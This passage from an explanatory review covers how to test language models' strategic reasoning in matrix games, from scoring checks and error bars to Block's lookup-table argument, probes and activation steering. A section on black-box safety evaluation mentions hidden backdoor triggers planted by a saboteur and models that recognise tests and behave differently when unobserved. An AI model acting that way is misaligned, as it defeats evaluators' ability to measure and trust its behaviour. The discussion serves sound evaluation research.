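Scorers often count an unreadable answer as wrong, so a model that struggles with the format can seem unable to reason. The answer format that Nie and colleagues used requires two lists of 12 probabilities for a 12×12 game. The table compares three ways of training their small model on solved games, again counting the best of four answers.

| Training games | Success on 7×7 | Readable answers on 12×12 | Success on 12×12 |
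|---|---|---|---|
| **2×2 and 3×3** | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| **3×3 to 5×5** | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| **2×2 to 5×5, with written working** | 50% | 93% | 4% |

All three models failed on 12×12 games, but not all in the same way. The model trained on 3×3 to 5×5 games was the best of them on 7×7, but it never produced a readable strategy on 12×12, so its zero there is not evidence about its strategies. The other two nearly always wrote readable answers and still failed, so unreadable answers explain only part of the collapse at this size.

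A low score can even hide mostly correct answers. On 30 games with 20×20 matrices made up mostly of zeros, the model trained on exploitability succeeded in 7%, or two games. Only 2.5% of its 120 answers were readable, which is three answers, so at least two of those three were good. (They don't show much reasoning, since giving every action the same probability solved all 30 games.)

### Checks to run, in order

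1. Save every raw answer, along with the recorded move, the number of tokens used and the reason the model stopped. Then check that each recorded move appears in the raw answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their study because they had kept the transcripts.

2. Count invalid answers separately for each model and game, and never replace them with a move. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly records whether a run finished properly separately from whether its result was correct. Leaving out invalid answers can bias the score too, because a model may run out of tokens on the hardest decisions. If 80% of answers are valid and 60% of those are bluffs, the true bluff rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Raising the token limit and rerunning the game is better than guessing.

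3. Solve the game as implemented. Run the program's own scoring code on every combination of moves and calculate the equilibrium from the results. This also exposes games that can't distinguish between players. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's word-matching game, both players always received the same score, so every model had the same rating however it played. The first release had taken the equal ratings as a sign that the task was trivially easy.

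4. Run a random player and a silent player through the scorer. The random player shows what chance earns, and the silent one should get no score at all. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Many of those tasks required the agent to refuse a request, and the scorer checked only that the database hadn't changed.

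5. Report single-sample results as well as the best of several. Llama-3-8B's 61% success rate on Nie and colleagues' 5×5 games falls to 36% if only its first answer counts. Choosing the best answer requires a scorer that can already recognise a good solution, which a player in a real game doesn't have.

6. Give error bars. For a success rate p measured on n independent games, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 games it is at most 7.1 percentage points, when p is one half, and the 95% interval then extends about 14 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many games.

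This formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. A model that solves none of 50 games gets a standard error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 5.8% would still fail all 50 about one time in 20. The formula also assumes independent observations, which ten rounds of one game are not, because each move can depend on the ones before it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore resampled whole games, drawing them at random with replacement thousands of times and recalculating the result each time.

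An average can misrepresent a model's behaviour even when its margin of error is small. In one version of Foster's game, the equilibrium was to choose each action half the time. In all 1,440 replies, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma's overall rate was exactly 50%, with a margin of error of under 3 percentage points. Every choice was predictable from the order of the actions, but only separate results for each order would show this.

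## What no set of outputs can settle

Even when every score is correct, a behavioural test records only which actions a model chose. More games narrow down the explanations for those choices, but some rival explanations would remain however many games were added.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether behaviour alone could ever be enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. His target was the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The strongest version of this idea defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. Block's argument against it has four steps:

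1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A very large team of programmers could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store this list. After each message, it would find a stored conversation that starts in the same way as the current one and type the next line. It could then reply sensibly to anything.
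4. This machine does nothing except search a list, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as searching a list of other people's answers, and doesn't require a machine to process information as people do.

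A similar machine for games would store the solution to every payoff matrix. It would give the equilibrium of a matrix that no textbook contains, and its answer would change whenever a change in the payoffs changed the solution, but it would never compare two payoffs.

Block's argument shows that behaviour does not define intelligence, but behaviour could still be evidence of it. Block accepts that we normally judge a system by what it can do, and adds only that this evidence can mislead us. In his example, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we can't judge his own ability from his brilliant moves. Until then, it is reasonable to think he is a strong player, because very few people who play that well are relaying someone else's moves.

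One logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and Block says he needs no more than that. But the strength of evidence depends on how probable the rival explanations are. The lookup table and a model that calculates perfectly would give the same answers, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A tester can reject the table only with a reason to think it improbable before the test begins.

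### Why a complete table would be too large

The size of the table is that reason. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour of conversation contains about 100 sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block can answer that his machine only has to be logically possible, but a tester only cares about models that someone could build.

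Such a table grows quickly with matrix size for Nie and colleagues' random matrices, which have whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9. A phone could store the solutions to all 130,321 of the 2×2 matrices, but there are about 9 × 10³¹ of size 5×5. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, so even at one byte per solution, it could store fewer than one in 10¹⁹ of the 5×5 solutions.

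The real margin is smaller, because a well-designed table could leave a lot out. Block himself suggests that programmers might find many tricks for saving memory without making the machine any smarter. Two such tricks work here:

- **Ignoring the order of actions.** Shuffling the rows and columns of a 5×5 matrix gives up to 5! × 5! = 14,400 versions of the same game, and the table needs only one of them.
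- **Rounding the payoffs.** The table could sort payoffs into five levels, which changes each payoff by at most 1.5. The solution to the rounded game then has an exploitability of at most 3 in the real one. After division by twice the payoff range, this is below the 0.10 threshold whenever the range is at least 16, as it is in about 95% of random 5×5 games.

With both tricks, the table needs about 5²⁵/14,400, or 2 × 10¹³, entries. At ten bytes per entry, it would be only about a hundred times larger than the trillion-weight model. To rule out a table, a tester should therefore allow for approximate answers when counting games, and use larger matrices if the table would not be much larger than the model. For 7×7 games, the table would still need about 7 × 10²⁶ entries with the same tricks.

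In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber considers a definition of intelligence that includes a limit on size. Under this definition, an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already answered that anyone who adds a condition like this has conceded his point, since it concerns what goes on inside the machine. He is right, but a tester needs to know very little about the inside of the machine to apply the condition. The hardware limits how much a model can store, and a tester can estimate that limit without understanding any of the weights.

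Shieber also compares the Turing Test to an interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which a verifier asks randomly chosen questions. Someone who can't do what they claim may answer a few questions correctly by luck, but each added question makes it less likely that they get them all right. A table that covers half of all possible games would pass 20 random ones only about once in a million attempts. The test works only if the tester draws the games at random after the model's training has ended.

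### Short rules that pass the same tests

The reply from size does not rule out compact heuristics. Maximin takes a few lines of code and applies to a matrix of any size. Block anticipated this too, and suggested a hybrid machine that combines a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mostly by looking for keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

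A tester can rule out any particular rule by finding a game in which it gives the wrong action, but nobody can list every short rule in advance. Some combinations of rules will match the best response in every game tested and differ from it elsewhere. But if a short program gives the right answer for every matrix of every size, it is a method for solving matrices, and we have little reason to keep calling it a heuristic. We would still be uncertain about other kinds of games, such as those in which the right action depends on a particular opponent.

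### Different goals and beliefs, same choice

Even if we know that a model calculated its choice, we can't tell from the choice alone what it wanted or believed. Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach about someone who wants an ice cream. They will take the one in front of them only if they know what it is and have no stronger reason to refuse it. What people do depends on their desires and beliefs together, so different combinations can lead to the same behaviour.

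The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows this with two actions. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Four different players would all cooperate.

| Player | Reason for cooperating | Told that the other has cooperated | Told that the other has defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants points and expects the other to make the same choice** | 8 is more than 5 | Defects | Defects |
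| **Wants the highest total for both players** | The total is 16 or 10, against 10 for defecting | Cooperates | Has no preference |
| **Wants points but always picks the worse action by mistake** | Cooperating looks better to it but earns less | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Wants to lose points and picks the best action for that** | Cooperating earns less | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Telling the player what the other has done separates the first player from the rest. A game in which cooperating is better for everyone would separate the second from the last two. But no game can separate a player who wants points and always chooses wrongly from one who wants to lose points and always chooses correctly. These two players have opposite goals and opposite methods, and the two differences cancel out. The same happens in the quantal response formula, where the probability of an action depends on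 exp(λ × U), so changing the signs of both λ and U leaves every probability the same.

We rule out the always-mistaken player by assuming that players are roughly rational. Testers make a similar assumption whenever they tell a model to maximise its points and then treat every departure from the best response as an error. A model trained to be agreeable may instead have calculated correctly but given some weight to the other player's payoff.

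Well-chosen comparisons can still separate the more plausible explanations. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, examined why models seem to treat copies of themselves differently from other players. A model might have the goal of favouring its own kind, or it might believe that a copy will choose as it does. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. This supports the second explanation, which corresponds to the first player in the table.

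Fitting beliefs and goals to a model's choices can't replace such comparisons. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some goal, given some beliefs. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to fit beliefs and a goal even to an agent that acts purely at random, which needs neither.

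### When choices reveal a model of the environment

Richens and colleagues distinguish between an agent's goal, its environment and its policy, meaning the action it takes in each situation. Planning means working out the best policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues prove a result for the remaining case, recovering the environment from the goals and the policy.

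In their theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability p. They make these assumptions:

- The agent sees the current state in full.
- The probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions.
- The agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances.

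The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any agent could have. The theorem then gives a way to estimate each p from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10, 0.075 when n is 100 and 0.024 when n is 1,000. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

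The proof uses goals that force a choice between two predictions. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.35. The agent reaches its goal if it presses a left button and then succeeds at most k times in the next 20 attempts, or if it presses a right button and then succeeds more than k times. The chance of at most 6 successes is about 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 60%. An optimal agent will therefore press the right button when k is 6 or less and the left button when k is 7 or more. Someone who sees where it switches can infer that the probability of success is close to 7/20.

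The result applies to any agent that meets the conditions, however it works inside, including a lookup table with the right action for every goal. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Block's argument. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model of the environment. They don't prove that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

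They also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on success. Their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, so the condition may be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

### Applying the theorem to games with opponents

To a player, an opponent with a fixed rule is part of the environment. If the rock-paper-scissors opponent that copies the model's last move 90% of the time never switched rules, its probabilities would stay the same, and play could always get from any situation to any other. A model that could pursue many long goals against this opponent would have to encode those probabilities in its choices, and a tester could recover them without looking at the weights. That would be strong behavioural evidence that the model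 had learned how its opponent plays.

Few tests of language models come close to these conditions, for several reasons:

- **Many games last one move.** Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action. An agent can be optimal for all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Good play in a single-round matrix game therefore falls outside the main result.
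- **Some mistakes are permanent.** Once a model has defected against grim trigger, it can't return to mutual cooperation within the match.
- **Opponents learn.** *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how records of past play become unreliable when every player keeps changing its policy, and how players who model each other create a hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. We could treat the opponent's memory as part of the state, but the model can't see that memory.
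- **Tests set too few goals.** A tester usually gives the model one goal, such as winning points. The theorem requires success at a range of goals with several steps each.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, as language models do, if δ is below one half. An agent that always chose between the two buttons by coin toss would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

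Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully see, such as a card game with hidden hands. This extension is less useful than it seems because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

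Even where the theorem applies, it recovers only how an opponent behaves and doesn't show whether the model represents the opponent's beliefs or has just learned which moves tend to follow which. This distinction hardly matters in a game against a simple copier, but it is needed to measure how many steps a model reasons about its opponent.

### Conditions that the test never included

A model may play well in nearly all test games but badly under some condition that the test rarely includes. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how far this can mislead a tester who sees only outputs. Suppose the condition occurs in a share ε of test games but a larger share δ of games in actual use, and raises the model's failure rate by L. Compare this model with one that behaves identically except that the condition doesn't affect it.

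The probability that m randomly drawn test games all lack the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case, the two models produce the same results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their failure rates in use differ by δL, so the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's bound on the expected error, (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, has the same form as the bound from this argument but is half as large.

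For example, a model might fail whenever the payoffs are in millions of dollars and never otherwise. If one test game in 10,000 has such payoffs (ε = 1/10,000), a set of 1,000 test games will include none about 90% of the time, and the model will get a perfect score. If half of the games in actual use have such payoffs, it will fail half the time. The tester would need ln(20)/ε, or about 30,000, games for a 95% chance of including at least one with such payoffs.

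Srivastava's lower bound is weaker for testers who choose games deliberately. If they can base each query on earlier answers, the bound is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than 0.00003 in this example. The proof of that bound places the failures at random, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. Srivastava has to assume a trigger hidden by cryptography to make the failures common in use but impossible to find. A saboteur might plant such a trigger, but payoffs in millions of dollars are easy to test once someone thinks of them. Testers should find out how people will use the model and include those conditions, even if they would be rare in a random sample of games.

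Some conditions are hard to think of. Few testers would have varied the format of a persona, as Ye and colleagues did, without reason to suspect that it mattered. The hardest case is a model that recognises tests, because its behaviour then changes only when nobody is testing it.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

Someone deciding whether to let a model negotiate may need only a reliable forecast of its choices, not an explanation of how it makes them. Za and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game scenarios and developed a forecasting method that needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios. In held-out scenarios, the average R² was 0.51 and the highest was 0.70. R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that the forecasts account for. It is 1 if the forecasts are perfect and 0 if they always equal the average.

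An R² of 0.51 from so few scenarios is useful, but it still leaves large errors. The typical error is √(1 − 0.51) = 0.7 times the error from always forecasting the average. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the forecasts would typically be off by about 21 points. At the highest R², they would still be off by about 16.

A forecasting method of this kind works only if new situations resemble the calibration scenarios. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational moved different models in opposite directions. Someone who had calibrated a model without this instruction could not have used other models' reactions to predict which way it would move.

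An explanation of how a model chooses is most useful in unfamiliar situations. If we knew that a model computed best responses, we could predict its choice in a new kind of game from the payoffs and its beliefs. If we knew instead that it followed maximin, we could predict which games it would get wrong. But an explanation based only on the tested games may fail in the same new games as a statistical forecast.

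Testers can estimate how serious this problem is by holding out a whole kind of condition instead of random scenarios. They might calibrate on prose prompts and forecast choices for bullet-point prompts, or calibrate on fixed opponents and forecast play against opponents that learn. They should report R² separately for each kind, because a respectable average R² can include a kind with R² below zero, which means the forecasts were less accurate than always guessing the mean.

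## Adding evidence from inside the model

Two computations that always give the same outputs can differ in their intermediate numbers. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of such numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers while the model plays, or change them and see whether its move changes.

### Probes, steering and the logit lens

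A linear probe is a formula that predicts some fact, such as whether the opponent defected in the last round, from the model's activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and usually converts the result into a probability. Researchers fit w and b on games where they know the answer, then test the probe on other games. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

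Activation steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects the choice. Researchers choose a direction v, a list of numbers as long as h, and replace h with h + αv while the model runs. If the choice changes as α changes, activity along v can influence the choice. In a variant called clamping, they first remove the part of h along v and then add a fixed amount c of v.

The logit lens helps locate where in the model a choice forms. It applies the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to an earlier layer. The result is the move the model would favour if it stopped there. Readings from early layers are less reliable, because training fitted that last step only to the final layer's activations.

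### Decoding what a model has worked out

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played repeated 2×2 matrix games, a three-player poker game with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word. The researchers recorded activations just before each model chose, and used probes to estimate five hidden facts, such as how often the opponent chose each action or which card it held. They also asked the models about the same facts.

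The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't use an ordinary trained probe.

This comparison favours the probes. In the matrix games, each probe was fitted on 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had no such examples. The program drew each opponent's probability of choosing A uniformly from between 0 and 1. If an opponent has chosen A three times out of three, the best estimate of that probability is therefore 4/5 rather than the observed frequency of 1. A probe can learn this correction from examples, but a model that doesn't know how the program chose its opponents has less reason to make it.

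A probe might also perform the calculation that researchers attribute to the model. If the activations only store the opponent's past moves, a probe that takes a weighted sum of them can count the moves itself. As a control for Llama in the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the information in the prompt, including the past moves and the payoffs. This formula estimated the opponent's mix of actions almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success in these games is weak evidence that Llama had counted the moves.

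The control did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium, while the probe did clearly better. A weighted sum of the payoffs can't give the equilibrium in general. In the zero-sum game from the first section, for example, the probability of row 1 is a ratio, (1 + 2)/(3 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 3/7. So Llama must have transformed the payoffs in a way that made the equilibrium easier to read. A stricter control would be to fit the probe to a copy of Llama with random weights, because even an arbitrary transformation can make some quantities easier to read.

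The decoded estimates became less responsive during long games. If one type of opponent chooses A 28% of the time and another 63%, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In Llama, the decoded odds changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. A test of only a few rounds would not detect this.

### Accurate estimates and poor moves

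Sobotka and colleagues tested how well the models used this information by calculating the best response to each decoded estimate in 1,000 random matrix games. In about 95% of games, that response would have earned the models more than their own play did.

That figure counts gains of any size. The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would count as falling short of the best response. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama earned 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, which is what it would earn by choosing the better action about 67% of the time in every game. Acting on the decoded estimates would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

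Failing to use an estimate of the opponent explains only part of this loss. With independent random payoffs, a player has a dominant action in half of all 2×2 games. In the researchers' example prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses A in that game has failed to compare the payoffs. Separate results for games with and without a dominant action would show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

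Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

Steering gave further evidence that the link between estimate and action was weak. In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent's strategy. This moved the models' choices closer to those they made against an opponent with that strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about chance.

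A tester who had seen only the moves would have underestimated how much these models had worked out. Asking the models for predictions would have helped, but their stated estimates were usually less accurate than the ones decoded by probes. A model can also play well when a probe finds little. In another experiment, the prompt described two possible types of opponent by their payoffs alone, and the model had to work out which type it faced. The probes were least accurate here, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

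### Cooperation triggered by a word

In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50-round games against copies of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of all ten runs when they had to answer with one word. They did so even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium.

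The models' choice to cooperate must have depended on the words used for the actions. They kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but the effect disappeared when "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced with neutral labels. A principle about helping the other player would apply equally well under neutral labels. So would a long-term plan based on the payoffs, since mutual cooperation earns each player 150 points over 50 rounds and mutual defection earns 50. Tests that vary only the story or the payoffs would not have revealed this dependence on wording.

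Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested how well the models found equilibria without the misleading words, using 48 randomly generated 2×2 games whose actions were called Circle and Square. They measured how far the players' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium, where 0 is a match and 2 is the maximum distance. The table shows their published results averaged by type of game, along with the distance for two players who each choose Circle exactly half the time.

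| Type of game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social dilemma (6 games)** | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| **Other games with two dominant actions (6)** | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| **One player has a dominant action (12)** | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| **Two equilibria in single actions (12)** | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
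| **Only a mixed equilibrium (12)** | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

No model was good at finding equilibria in general. Qwen2.5-72B came close when both players had a dominant action and the game wasn't a social dilemma. When the only equilibrium was mixed, all four models were further from it on average than players who split their choices evenly.

A model can score a distance of 0 and still play poorly, because the measure uses only overall frequencies. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. At temperature 0, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step. Each chose heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but the same player won all 50 rounds. The prompt for this game also stated the equilibrium, so even perfect play wouldn't have shown that a model could find it.

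### Steering Llama-3-8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause of cooperation inside Llama-3-8B, the one model that didn't show the effect. It cooperated in only about one in 50 rounds of the named game, so these experiments can't explain why the larger models always cooperated.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens and found that Llama-3-8B gave cooperating a probability of 95% just before its final layer, but 39% after it. They interpret this as a cooperative tendency that the final layer partly corrects. The tendency must come from pretraining, because the version of the model without instruction training also showed it. In that version, the final layer didn't correct it. They suggest that the model absorbed the tendency from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, which would make it a form of imitation, but they haven't tested this explanation.

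The researchers could then shift the model's choice using a single direction in its activations. Steering against this direction reduced the probability of cooperating from about 38% to under 1%, and steering along it raised the probability to 82%. Clamping had an even larger effect. The table compares the saved direction with three directions they re-extracted later and three they drew at random.

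| Direction | Probability of cooperating, clamped at −30 | Probability of cooperating, clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Saved direction** | 0% | 93% |
| **Three directions extracted afresh** | 2–5% | 8–51% |
| **First random direction** | 79% | 11% |
| **Second random direction** | 4% | 6% |
| **Third random direction** | 86% | 4% |

The saved direction clearly influences the choice, but the table gives two reasons to doubt that it represents cooperation. First, the three new directions were very similar to each other but almost at right angles to the saved one, and clamping them had much less effect. Second, two of the three random directions also changed the choice substantially. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the random directions as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. If we reverse the first and third, they raise cooperation from 11%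 to 79% and from 4% to 86%, almost as much as the saved direction does. Testing many more random directions would allow an estimate of how often such an effect occurs by chance.

The percentages also compare only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", ignoring everything else the model might write. The researchers used plain text without the usual chat format, and Llama-3-8B often didn't answer with either word. Without steering, it continued one prompt with a request to respond, and strong steering made it produce repeated nonsense characters, although clamping left its text fluent. The results therefore show that the researchers could control the relative probability of two words, but this may not carry over to the model's behaviour in a normal game.

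Software errors can mislead researchers here as much as in behavioural tests. An earlier version of the paper reported that switching off certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, had no effect on the choice, but the code had never switched the heads off. The corrected experiment first switches off a whole layer and checks that the output changes. Researchers should run a check like this before reporting that an intervention had no effect.

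### Information that the model never uses

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's choice. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clear case of this in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain activations in the final layer, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

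Inspecting the probe's weights isn't enough either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and the researchers had to intervene on the features to identify those that did.

The 95% figure from Sobotka and colleagues concerns what someone could earn with the estimate decoded from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. They define a belief as an accurate estimate that a probe can read, even if the model doesn't act on it, so a model can have an accurate belief about its opponent and still choose by habit. Finding the belief therefore doesn't establish strategic reasoning. A researcher would also have to change the estimate and show that the model then makes the move the payoffs require.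 In a game with a dominant action, for example, the move should stay the same.

Outsiders can't run any of these experiments on closed models, because companies don't release the weights or activations. Sobotka and colleagues could only ask GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their estimates and compare the answers with their moves. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated estimates in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap between estimates and moves therefore seems much smaller in this newer model than in the open ones, at least in the simplest games. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can check whether the model's activations contain better estimates than the ones it states.

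## Separating what a model can do from what it shows

A model that has a good estimate of its opponent and still plays badly can do more than it shows. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals, so they distinguish competence (what a creature knows) from performance (what it does when tested). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that tests of machines need this distinction too, because a failure may come from a superficial constraint rather than a missing ability.

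Firestone describes one failure that seems to hide an ability and another that seems to reflect a real lack of it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to know. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability itself than their failure to speak.

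Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a language model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if aiming at their sum is the best explanation of its output. The definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

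One behavioural check for whether a model is trying to do a task is whether its output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. In games, this means checking sensitivity and invariance together. The check excludes accidental successes. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also give 57 for 24 + 34.

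Harding and Sharadin suggest discarding outputs that fail the check and judging the model on the rest, which can overstate a model's ability in games with two actions. Suppose a model gets each game right with probability 0.8, independently, and the tester pairs each game with a version in which the other action is best. The model changes its answer if it gets both versions right (probability 0.64) or both wrong (0.04). If the tester keeps only those pairs, the model's success rate rises from 80% to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Harding and Sharadin warn that results mean less when the model rarely tries. A tester who discards answers should report how many, along with the score with and without them.

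### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model that passes a test designed to rule out luck, recall and the likely heuristics has shown that it can reason strategically, at least in games like those tested. A model that fails may still have this ability, because the test may not have elicited it.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the prompt is better at eliciting it. Suppose a prompt elicits an ability in 60% of the models that have it, and models without it always fail. A failure then multiplies the odds that a model lacks the ability by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the prompt worked on 95% of the models with the ability, a failure would multiply those odds by 20. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence only if they have different causes. Ten rewordings of a prompt may all fail because of the same 50-token output limit.

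A failure can still matter in practice even if the model could succeed under other conditions. If a company's software allows a model only one token per move, a tester should measure its play under that restriction. Harding and Sharadin treat performance under such a restriction as a narrower question about what the model can do in one setting.

### Bringing out an ability or supplying it

Stronger elicitation makes failures more informative, but it can make successes less so, because the help may contain part of the answer. One control is to give the same help to a player that lacks the ability, such as a much weaker model or a simple program. If that player also succeeds, the help is probably supplying the ability.

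The mildest way to help a model is to make the prompt clearer. Explaining the payoffs or the answer format removes an obstacle without telling the model how to choose, but explaining the method supplies part of the ability being tested. Zhang and Sarkar's prompts explained the method for the higher levels, so the models only had to carry it out. A tester can remove such hints one at a time to see which ones the model needs.

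Letting a model write out its reasoning gives it less outside help, because the model produces the text itself. DeepSeek's model predicted a player's next move far better with written reasoning switched on, and nobody had given it the answer. We can therefore count this as an ability of the model, though one that depends on having room to reason. The same conclusion doesn't follow if the tester writes the first steps or gives the model a template to fill in.

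### One attempt and many attempts

A tester can also let the model try several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over a set of problems.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 games out of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After further training, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 games and no chance on the other 40. The table shows how many games it solves on average.

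| Attempts per game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8 | 54 |
| **10** | 52 | 60 |
| **14** | 62 | 60 |
| **100** | 80 | 60 |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the original solves more games with 14 or more. The first row is usually more useful for choosing a model to negotiate, because a real negotiation rarely allows a second try. The last row is more relevant to whether training enabled the model to solve games that the original could not.

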